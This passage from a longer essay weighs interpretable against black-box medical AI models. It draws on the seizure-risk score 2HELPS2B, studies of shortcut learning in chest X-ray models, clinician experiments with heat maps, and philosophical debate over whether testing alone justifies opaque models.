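Many hospitals cannot offer continuous monitoring because they lack staff and money. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore applied the score to ordinary recordings in Taiwan, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. The share of patients who later had a seizure rose from 12% at a score of 1 to 100% at a score of 4 or more, though only five recordings scored that high.

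Westover estimates that at least 90% of hospitals with any EEG service in intensive care use the score, though this is a developer's impression and not a survey result. He also says, in Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, that the score saves lives because doctors can monitor people whose seizures they would otherwise miss. That could well be true if hospitals use the freed machines for such patients, but the Texas study measured only hours of monitoring, not whether patients did better.

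### What simplicity contributed

Westover says the score is widely used partly because it is simple. A doctor can add up six small numbers without software, and the mnemonic makes the items easy to remember. According to Valaparla and colleagues, the score also made EEG reports clearer to doctors with little EEG training. These advantages come from ease of use, which is only part of interpretability. The pneumonia model, with its 46 graphs, is interpretable but needs a computer.

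The score is also free. According to Duke Today, Rudin says she can publish her models only because of public funding. A publicly funded neural network could be free too and would run on an ordinary computer, but each hospital would have to install and maintain it.

None of these studies compared the score with an equally accurate black box in clinical practice. In Texas, the template gave doctors a risk and a recommended monitoring time. A neural network could have supplied the same two numbers, and monitoring might have fallen just as much. Or doctors might have ignored a recommendation they could not check, or never adopted the network. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning hospitals to receive reports based on either the score or a network, then comparing monitoring times and missed seizures.

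Hospitals use proprietary AI in this setting. *Bedside to Bytes* describes a protocol in which software estimates how much of the last five minutes a patient spent in seizure, while doctors use 2HELPS2B to decide how long to monitor. The software and the scorecard do different jobs, so the protocol does not compare them.

### Models that read the EEG

Five of the six items need a specialist to recognise the patterns. Researchers had to complete training and pass an exam before entering data for the 2017 study. Anyone can check the addition, but a doctor without that training has to trust the specialist about whether a wave was sharp or a pattern was on one side.

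Researchers have built neural networks for this step whose reasoning users can follow through examples. The network in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022) sorts 50-second EEG samples into six classes: seizures, four of the repeating or rhythmic patterns, and everything else. It learns 45 reference cases, called **prototypes**, and classifies a new sample by how closely it resembles each one. Thirty prototypes each belong to a single class, while the other 15 each lie between two classes because some recordings do not clearly fit either.

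*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) applies a similar approach to the isolated spikes that earn a point for "E". Its model finds earlier recordings that resemble the new one, so a doctor can check whether the comparison is fair.

These networks are only partly interpretable. A doctor can see which examples the network relied on, but a neural network still computes the features that make two recordings count as similar. The 2025 model reduces this problem by including the spike's shape and location, which clinicians also look at, in its measure of similarity. If a network reported "lateralized pattern, 1 point" to a doctor using 2HELPS2B, the doctor could follow the sum exactly but would have to judge from the examples whether the recording showed that pattern.

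## Shortcuts in chest X-ray models and whether explanations reveal them

The seizure score depends on a specialist who first turns the EEG into six findings. Most chest X-ray models instead compute a probability of disease directly from the image. Some have reached high AUCs by learning a **shortcut**, a feature, such as the type of X-ray machine, that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Shortcuts seem a strong argument for interpretable models because a model that uses one can pass an ordinary test, though researchers found the best-known shortcuts in black boxes, without building an interpretable model.

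### Why images are harder than tables

A pixel in a chest X-ray has no fixed meaning, unlike the age column in a table, which always contains an age. The same pixel may show a rib in one patient and the heart in another who stood slightly lower, so a doctor would learn nothing from the weight a model gives it. Even a small image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) compares a neural network with a simpler model, logistic regression. Another neural network first had to convert each X-ray into 1,024 features for the regression, so a doctor could read all the regression's weights and still not know what any of the features were.

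Researchers have built interpretable models for some kinds of images, including mammograms, but the usual approach is to explain a black box with a heat map. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients, which works as follows for each pixel:

1. Take the patient's X-ray and a comparison X-ray from someone without COVID-19.
2. Blend the two images, and measure how much the model's output changes when the pixel in the blend becomes slightly brighter.
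3. Multiply this by the difference in the pixel's brightness between the two X-rays.
4. Repeat with many blends and many comparison X-rays, and take the average.

If x is the patient's X-ray, x′ the comparison, α the share of x in the blend and f the model's output, then

importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

If a pixel is 0.5 units brighter in the patient's X-ray than in the comparisons, and the output rises by 0.02 per unit of brightness, the pixel's importance is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The heat map colours the pixels with the highest values. A doctor can see from the map that a corner of the image mattered, but not what about it mattered, which is Rudin's objection to heat maps.

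### Pneumonia at different hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neural networks for detecting pneumonia work at hospitals that did not supply their training data. It used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table shows the AUCs.

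| Training data | New patients from the same source | Patients in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources has by far the highest AUC in the first column, but most of that advantage came from telling the two hospitals apart. Its AUC was only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone, about the same as the networks trained on one source.

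This helped because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. About 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients' risk by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, would give an AUC of 0.861.

The network trained on both sources still had the highest AUC in Indiana, so the shortcut did not make it useless. The danger is that a hospital would buy it expecting 0.93 and get about 0.82. (Even that figure is uncertain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.)

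The researchers then created the shortcut on purpose. They trained networks on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

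As the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia, the networks did better on new patients from the same hospitals and worse in Indiana. The same happened to a lesser degree when the NIH had the higher rate. This is good evidence that the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, because little else changed between the rows.

Another network correctly identified the source of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays more than 99.9% of the time. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

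Using X-rays from a single hospital would not fully solve the problem either. A network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% compared with 33%). The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

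### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way to see what such models learn. Their first dataset, like the earlier teams', combined two collections: 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 NIH X-rays of people without the disease. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

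The networks did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. The gap remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. This makes it less likely that the gap was an ordinary effect of **distribution shift**, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Such a difference could arise because scientific papers, for example, may show unusually clear cases. The gap also remained with simpler models, including the logistic regression on 1,024 features, so using a simpler model did not protect against shortcuts.

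Heat maps often highlighted the shoulders, the edges of the image and the letters that mark left and right. To check whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the patient without it, enough to raise a predicted risk of 0.01% to 99%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted risk.

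The University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021) describes the models as ignoring clinically significant signs. This description seems too strong, because some heat maps also highlighted the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease accounted for a minority of the models' performance.

Better data would have prevented some of this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each check a dataset for one kind of shortcut. The networks could use image sharpness and contrast to separate patients with and without COVID-19 in COVIDx, a popular dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

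### Shortcuts in current models

Both studies used a network design from 2017. Newer models learn from many more X-rays and often from radiologists' written reports, but studies from 2026 still find shortcuts in them.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add a disease to X-rays of healthy people while leaving the rest of the image mostly unchanged. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. In four publicly available models, adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of unrelated ones. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentiles.

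The test probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the generator often added an enlarged heart that the researchers had not asked for, and a model that predicted an enlarged heart in those images was right. This happened in 92% of images when the researchers asked for fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% for each of the other diseases.

Training on the edited images mostly removed the shortcut and improved the AUC for five of six diseases on data from other hospitals. But models trained on much more data were usually more accurate on that data. For pneumonia in Spanish patients, training on the edited images raised the AUC only from 0.664 to 0.675, while Ark+, one of the models trained on more data, reached 0.877. So a model with some shortcuts can still be the better choice.

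Another long-known shortcut involves collapsed lungs. Doctors treat these with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A model that relies on the tube will seem accurate but may miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, treatment has affected the data. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on patients with drains and 0.770 on those without. For MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and text, the paper reports 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

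The gap is much smaller, but the labels make it hard to interpret. For patients without a collapsed lung, the drain labels came from another network, and of five images the researchers checked, three were labeled "no drain" but showed one. MedCLIP's predictions were also poorly calibrated.

Some models that accept both images and questions barely use the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays. They kept each question but swapped the X-ray for one for which the opposite answer was correct. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes every time. The four systems that used the image changed only about half of the answers they had got right before the swap.

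A language model that never received the X-rays was right 55% of the time, more often than two of the systems that did. On 452 questions where the disease was always present, it scored 92% because it usually answered yes. In a separate test on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. All eight systems had freely downloadable weights, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

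### How researchers found the shortcuts

| Shortcut | How researchers found or confirmed it |
|---|---|
| Hospital of origin | Testing at another hospital, and varying the pneumonia rates in the training data |
| Letters and shoulder position | Testing at other hospitals, then making heat maps, then editing the images |
| Chest drains | Calculating separate AUCs for patients with and without drains |
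| Unrelated diseases | Adding a disease to the image |
| Wording of the question | Swapping the X-ray for another patient's |

All of these methods work on a black box, and most only require changing the input or choosing different test patients. This supports the view that good testing can replace reading the model. But the testing has to go well beyond calculating an AUC on new patients, and someone has to think of each test. For example, researchers would have to suspect that drains mattered before they thought to compare patients with and without them.

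Testing at other hospitals reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If more men than women have COVID-19 everywhere, a model that relies on sex will do well at those hospitals. Hospitals everywhere also use drains, so a model that relied on them could pass tests in several countries and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

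Heat maps can help by suggesting what to test. If one highlights a letter in the corner of an X-ray, a developer has reason to worry even without knowing how the model uses the letter. Heat maps help less when the shortcut overlaps the lungs or is spread across the image, such as sharpness or a scanner's background noise.

A heat map that looks sensible is weak evidence that a model is sound. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) report that heat maps for one X-ray classifier mostly highlighted the chest. The researchers could still recover information from related models about which part of a collection an image came from. This does not prove that the models used that information, but if they did, the heat maps would not have revealed it.

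DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to apply explanation methods before hospitals use a model. Their own study supports requiring developers to test the resulting explanations as well. Heat maps led the researchers to suspect that the letters mattered, and they confirmed this by swapping the letters. Without the swap, they would have had only a plausible explanation of the network's behavior.

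### Whether heat maps help doctors reject a wrong output

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help doctors, who usually have one patient and a few minutes, while a developer can study and edit thousands of images. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

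Each clinician first assessed two patients without a model and then six with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also received heat maps. For three of the six patients, they used a model they had deliberately biased. One such model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without a model and changed as follows with one.

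| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The clinicians did much worse with the biased model than they had alone, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm. The estimated benefit of the heat maps was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they might have helped by several points. But even with heat maps, the clinicians did worse than they had alone, and the lower end of the confidence interval for that loss was 4.9 points.

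In one example, the biased model's heat map clearly highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still wrongly diagnosed the patient with pneumonia. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both what a heat map is and what a particular one means. To reject the model's output, a doctor would have had to notice the bones, realize that they indicated age, and conclude that the model was relying on age instead of signs of infection.

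The results for the standard model are more encouraging. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points with heat maps and 2.9 without, although a difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance. If the difference is real, heat maps may help doctors find the relevant part of an X-ray, or they may only make doctors more willing to accept predictions, which would be harmful whenever the model was wrong.

### Whether people catch errors when they can see the whole model

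Rudin could reply that these were post-hoc explanations of a black box, and that doctors would do better with a model they could read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar idea in four randomised experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some could see the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and nearly all its predictions were the same in every group.

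The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than one of the same size with one bathroom. Someone who read the weights carefully could see that this was absurd.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though they would have done better if they had. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the model less than those who could not. The second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same results.

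In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and the difference in correcting errors disappeared. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights did worse again. The message improved people's estimates, and among those who got it, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

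The experiments were large, and the main result appeared three times. But the participants were not experts and had little at stake. A neurologist who uses the seizure score every week knows what each item means, and might notice an item with the wrong number of points more easily than a member of the public would notice a wrong price for a bathroom. The experiments also tested only linear models.

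A model's length probably matters too. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what models would predict and how a prediction would change with a different input. People made more mistakes as the number of arithmetic steps increased. This favours a six-item score over a model with dozens of curves, at least when users have to follow the model without a computer.

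### Developers and doctors

There is fairly strong evidence that developers can find defects by inspecting a model before release. Several independent teams have found shortcuts in X-ray models, and in many cases they confirmed them by editing images or changing the training data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their model of apartment prices put a large weight on bathrooms, so they knew what kind of apartment would expose a mistake. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

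It is less clear how much reading a model adds to testing it. None of these studies compared how many defects one team found with an interpretable model and another found with only a set of tests. For X-rays, that comparison would also need an interpretable model of similar accuracy, which these studies did not include. Heat maps and edited images are the methods that have found shortcuts in X-ray models, so there is more evidence for requiring them before release than for requiring an interpretable model.

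The evidence that explanations help a doctor catch an error at the bedside is much weaker. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant because it was randomised and involved clinicians, but it used written cases, one type of explanation and deliberately biased models. Together with the apartment experiments, it gives good reason to doubt that simply displaying a model's reasoning protects patients. None of these experiments tested doctors using a short score whose items they already knew, which is where Rudin's claim is most plausible.

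Warnings like the one in the apartment experiments might also help doctors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to alert users to unusual cases, and this model would work equally well alongside a black box. In radiology, it could warn a doctor that an X-ray came from a type of machine missing from the training data. Networks easily recognised hospitals and departments from X-rays, which suggests that the images contain enough information to do this.

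## Aspirin, lithium and the argument that tested results are enough

The tests that exposed shortcuts in X-ray models worked without anyone understanding the models. In 2019, Alex London, the philosopher who defended the pneumonia network's prediction about asthma, argued that medicine can rely on testing in general because it already does so for many drugs. Much of the later debate about black boxes in medicine responds to this argument.

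### London's argument

London starts from the reasons people have for expecting experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will hold, because engineers know most of the causes involved and can calculate their effects. Outsiders can then question the decision and hold the engineer to account. London thinks it is a mistake to expect the same of medicine, and argues as follows:

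1. Medical theory is often incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.
2. Medical theory is often wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually had a theory of why they should work.
3. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may not be able to say how, and an equally qualified doctor might decide differently.
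4. Careful testing is therefore a better reason to trust a treatment or a model than an explanation of how it works.

London supports the second step with three examples from medicine. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A plausible theory also led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow, until trials refuted that theory too. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing more cancer and dying more often than the control group.

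These cases show that a convincing explanation cannot replace a trial, but they are weaker evidence against having both an explanation and a trial. The surgeons who favoured radical mastectomy had a theory but no trial. A hospital using a well-tested points score has test results and can also see how the score is calculated. However, London adds that confidence in a theory can delay testing, and this could happen with a model whose reasoning looks sensible.

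Recent work on end-of-life care supports the third step. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues observe that doctors who judge further treatment futile must balance many factors, and often do so in a subjective and opaque way. But that might be a reason to want clearer decisions from doctors as well as models.

London's standard of testing requires much more than a high AUC on held-out patients. Regulators would approve a model only for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions. Developers would test it on several datasets and look for where it fails. Before hospitals adopted it, a trial would compare it with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients, and audits would continue afterwards.

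### The charge of "lethal prejudice"

London wrote that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". This charge applies only when there is no concrete assurance that other benefits to patients will make up for the risks of a less accurate model.

This charge is serious when accuracy differs. In the study of donated kidneys, the interpretable system flagged fewer kidneys for faster placement than XGBoost did, so anyone who prefers it has to explain what benefit to patients makes up for that. Pollack and colleagues point to mistaken rules that people could correct, but they have not yet shown that correcting them would save as many kidneys.

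When accuracy is similar, choosing the simpler model causes no extra missed diagnoses, so the charge's main premise no longer holds. Rudin's proposed mandate applies only in that case, so a person could accept both London's argument and the mandate. But some of London's other points would still count against requiring interpretable models.

One risk of interpretable models is that people may mistake a readable association for a cause. London mentions a model that linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of returning to hospital. This link doesn't tell a doctor how to keep patients from returning, and the doctor might draw a harmful conclusion from it. The simulated insulin example showed this risk, but users can also misapply a black box's predictions, as the pneumonia network showed.

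Another is that the accuracy may not be similar. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, argue that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true by definition, but hospitals choose between models that developers have built from limited data. Among those, the simpler one is sometimes more accurate, as the logistic regression was on British general practice records. The argument also allows the best explainable model to tie with the best model overall, and a tie is enough for the mandate to apply.

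### Other defences of tested black boxes

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, makes a similar case in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). Shah says doctors do not fully know how most of the 4,900 routinely prescribed drugs work, and use them because trials have shown they help. He compares a medical model to a weather forecast, which people can use without knowing how the forecaster worked it out, as long as it is usually right.

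The comparison with weather forecasting overlooks the effect of treatment. Rain does not depend on the forecast, so anyone can check the next day whether the forecaster was right. But a doctor who believes a patient is at high risk will treat the patient. If the patient then recovers, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked, so a medical model's record is harder to interpret than a forecaster's.

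Shah's other example is a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. Shah thinks doctors would be wrong to stop using such a model, even though they might distrust it, because they can act on an accurate warning by calling the family. But a priest's visit usually means that someone already knows the patient is dying. If the model relied heavily on such signs, its predictions would be accurate but give staff little new information. Someone who saw the inputs might suspect this problem, but a test of accuracy alone would not reveal it.

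Shah makes an exception for systems that automatically deny people loans, bail, job interviews, housing or health programmes. He thinks the law should require a causal explanation of those decisions to ensure they are fair.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended black boxes in 2021 with a theory called **computational reliabilism**. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a model's output if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the steps. Evidence of reliability includes checks against real data, robustness tests, the program's record in earlier use and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma add that even when an output is reliable, doctor and patient still have to discuss what to do.

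This theory has difficulty with models that are reliable for one group of patients and unreliable for another, like the older X-ray network that did much worse on patients without chest drains. A doctor should trust such a model's output for some patients and not others, but may not know that drains matter. Testing can measure reliability in each group once someone has identified the groups, and reading a model is one way to identify them.

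Da Silva (2023) defends black boxes on political grounds in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. He answers the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that institutions owe people reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests. Maclure accepts that human minds are opaque too, but says that courts, appeals and reviews make up for this because people must give reasons there and have them examined, and that black boxes have no equivalent.

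Da Silva argues that medicine already has institutions that can give public reasons for allowing a tool without knowing how it works, as they do for drugs. Ethics boards supervise trials, regulators review the safety of devices, some public health systems assess a product's costs and benefits before paying for it, and doctors follow professional guidelines. He imagines a model that keeps passing strict tests on varied populations, but for which the explanation method SHAP gives a bizarre account of which inputs matter. He would keep the model on the market and treat the odd result as a question for further research.

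This defence depends on how good the reviews are. Da Silva acknowledges that critics often find the reviewers' standards of evidence too low and that some products escape review. He therefore suggests stricter testing before approval for models that keep learning in use, with regular outside audits afterwards. He also limits his conclusion to "at least lower risk" tools, so it gives less support to a black box that makes decisions such as who goes to intensive care. A regulator would also find it harder to justify a black box to patients if an equally accurate model that doctors could read were available.

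### Whether models are like drugs

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the comparison with drugs misguided because medicine does not treat all its tools alike. A patient can take a pill without training, but only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways that the operator has to recognise and control. They think AI models are more like the machine because models can rely on accidental correlations, work worse for some social groups, or become unreliable when their input data change.

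Drugs also seem to transfer better from one hospital to another than models do. Blackman and Veerapen quote the objection that a model may fail at a second hospital in the same city, whereas researchers often expect a drug's effect in a trial to carry over to ordinary care. For example, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

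Blackman and Veerapen answer that these are problems with the data and the testing. A doctor might hesitate to prescribe lithium because the trials included few people of the patient's age. The doctor can judge a black box in the same way, by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. They add that an explainable model can also fail in a new hospital.

This comparison works for age or ethnicity, which doctors know to check, but less well for things nobody would think to compare, such as the metal token in the corner of an X-ray. The difference between models and drugs is therefore a good reason to test models in more places, and to repeat the tests when a hospital changes its equipment. Whether it is also a reason to require interpretable models depends on how often reading the model would reveal a problem that local testing missed.

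Unknown mechanisms can cause problems even with drugs. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) discusses what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "intellectual debt", which people build up when they use answers they do not understand. Doctors who do not know how a drug works may fail to foresee a dangerous interaction with another drug. Similarly, if one model diagnosed patients and another used its diagnoses to decide who received a scarce treatment, the combination might fail even if each model had passed its own tests.

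Cinà and colleagues also argue for combining testing with explanation. They think thorough testing should be the default, and that explanations can make it more efficient. Developers could save the cost of a trial by examining a model first and discarding it if its reasoning was medically implausible.

London's history of medicine shows a risk in this proposal. Surgeons would once have found it implausible that removing less tissue was as good as removing more, so experts screening models for plausibility might have rejected a correct one. The asthma pattern also looked implausible, although it correctly described the records. It would be safer to treat an implausible pattern as a reason for an extra test and base the decision on the result. Developers could do that with an interpretable model for little extra work, since they would have to test it anyway.

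### Accuracy in a test and benefit in use

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) give the fullest reply to London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning black boxes. But they think doctors can still have good reasons to prefer interpretable models, sometimes even when those models are less accurate.

They mainly argue that a model helps patients only if doctors respond to it well. Doctors may reject a model they cannot understand, however accurate it is. Psychologists have found that people often keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, a tendency they call **algorithm aversion**. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find the algorithm opaque.

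Suppose that 100 patients have a disease. A black box detects 90 of them, and doctors act on 70% of its correct warnings, so 63 patients get treatment. An interpretable model detects only 85, but doctors act on 80% of its correct warnings, so 68 get treatment. The less accurate model would help more people. (These figures are invented, and a full comparison would also have to count the false alarms that doctors acted on.)

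A Danish trial shows that such a gap between accuracy and benefit can occur. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a black-box model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and faster. But in a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who did not.

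The dispatchers seem to have disregarded many of the alerts, but nobody has studied why. They may have distrusted a system that gave no reasons, had too little training with it, or seen too many false alarms, each of which could send an ambulance to the wrong place. No group in the trial received explanations, so the trial doesn't show whether explanations would have helped.

The experiments on apartment prices count against this idea, because seeing the model's weights did not make people follow its predictions more closely. But the participants were members of the public, and Hatherley and colleagues are mainly concerned with experts, so the question remains open for doctors. Doctors would also need to reject the model's advice when it was wrong, and in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps did not significantly help clinicians do this.

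London asks for trials that measure what happens to patients, so Hatherley and colleagues are not quite fair to accuse him of assuming that greater accuracy necessarily leads to better health. Such a trial would have exposed the failure in Copenhagen. The criticism applies better to developers who treat a high AUC as proof that a model is ready for use. By London's standard, a less accurate model that led to better outcomes in a trial would be the right choice.

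Hatherley and colleagues also argue that even if doctors' preference for interpretable models is irrational, it gives developers a reason to build them, since doctors would be more likely to use them. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to sell a model soon, but a weaker basis for a lasting rule, because training and experience could change what doctors prefer.

### Consent and shared decisions

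Other arguments for interpretability concern what doctors owe patients. Doctors must obtain a patient's informed consent before treatment, and some of the writers Blackman and Veerapen review say that patients cannot really consent to a recommendation nobody can explain. Others say that if a doctor can explain how a diagnosis came about, patients who receive bad news keep more of their dignity and are more likely to accept the diagnosis and begin treatment.

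Defenders of black boxes reply that consent has never required knowledge of mechanisms. Da Silva points out that a rule requiring such knowledge would prevent doctors from prescribing lithium. In many countries, doctors must describe a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives, but need not tell patients if its mechanism is unknown. Da Silva would also have doctors who use AI tell patients when a model is opaque and report any odd audit results.

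Blackman and Veerapen also note that patients already consent to treatment for idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and for conditions that doctors diagnose only by ruling out the alternatives. They then argue that a doctor who has information besides the model's output can use it to explain the recommendation, while a doctor who has none could not judge the model's explanation anyway.

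An interpretable score can help doctors catch errors in a patient's data even when they can't judge whether its weights are right. A doctor can see that the patient got a point for an earlier seizure and ask whether it happened. The patient can also help, for example by saying that he had only been shivering. With a black box, the doctor could correct the input and run the model again, but would first need to suspect that the input was wrong and that it mattered.

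Patients want different things from treatment, which raises a separate problem for shared decisions. A model that recommends whichever cancer treatment gives the longest survival may be wrong for a patient who would rather have fewer months and spend them at home. Some critics conclude that black boxes threaten patients' autonomy. Defenders reply that the threat comes from leaving patients without a choice, which an interpretable model could do just as easily. A developer can state what a black box is designed to achieve without revealing how it works, or have it predict the results of each treatment and let the patient choose. This reply is convincing about goals, but a patient who asks whether the model has already accounted for some personal circumstance may still not get an answer.

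### What the public would trade

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers chose each jury's 18 members to resemble the English population. The jurors spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI, then voted for one of three systems for each use.

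| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors strongly preferred the most accurate system in both medical cases, but not in recruitment or criminal justice. In the medical cases, they mentioned saving lives and avoiding wasted kidneys. In the other two, they thought an explanation would help people do better in future and help others find bias. HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, reports that most jurors saw no general need to explain automated decisions when people would not usually explain their own.

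One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". A patient who did not get the kidney might want to know why. Of the 36 jurors, 13 thought it at least fairly important for people to receive an explanation in the kidney case.

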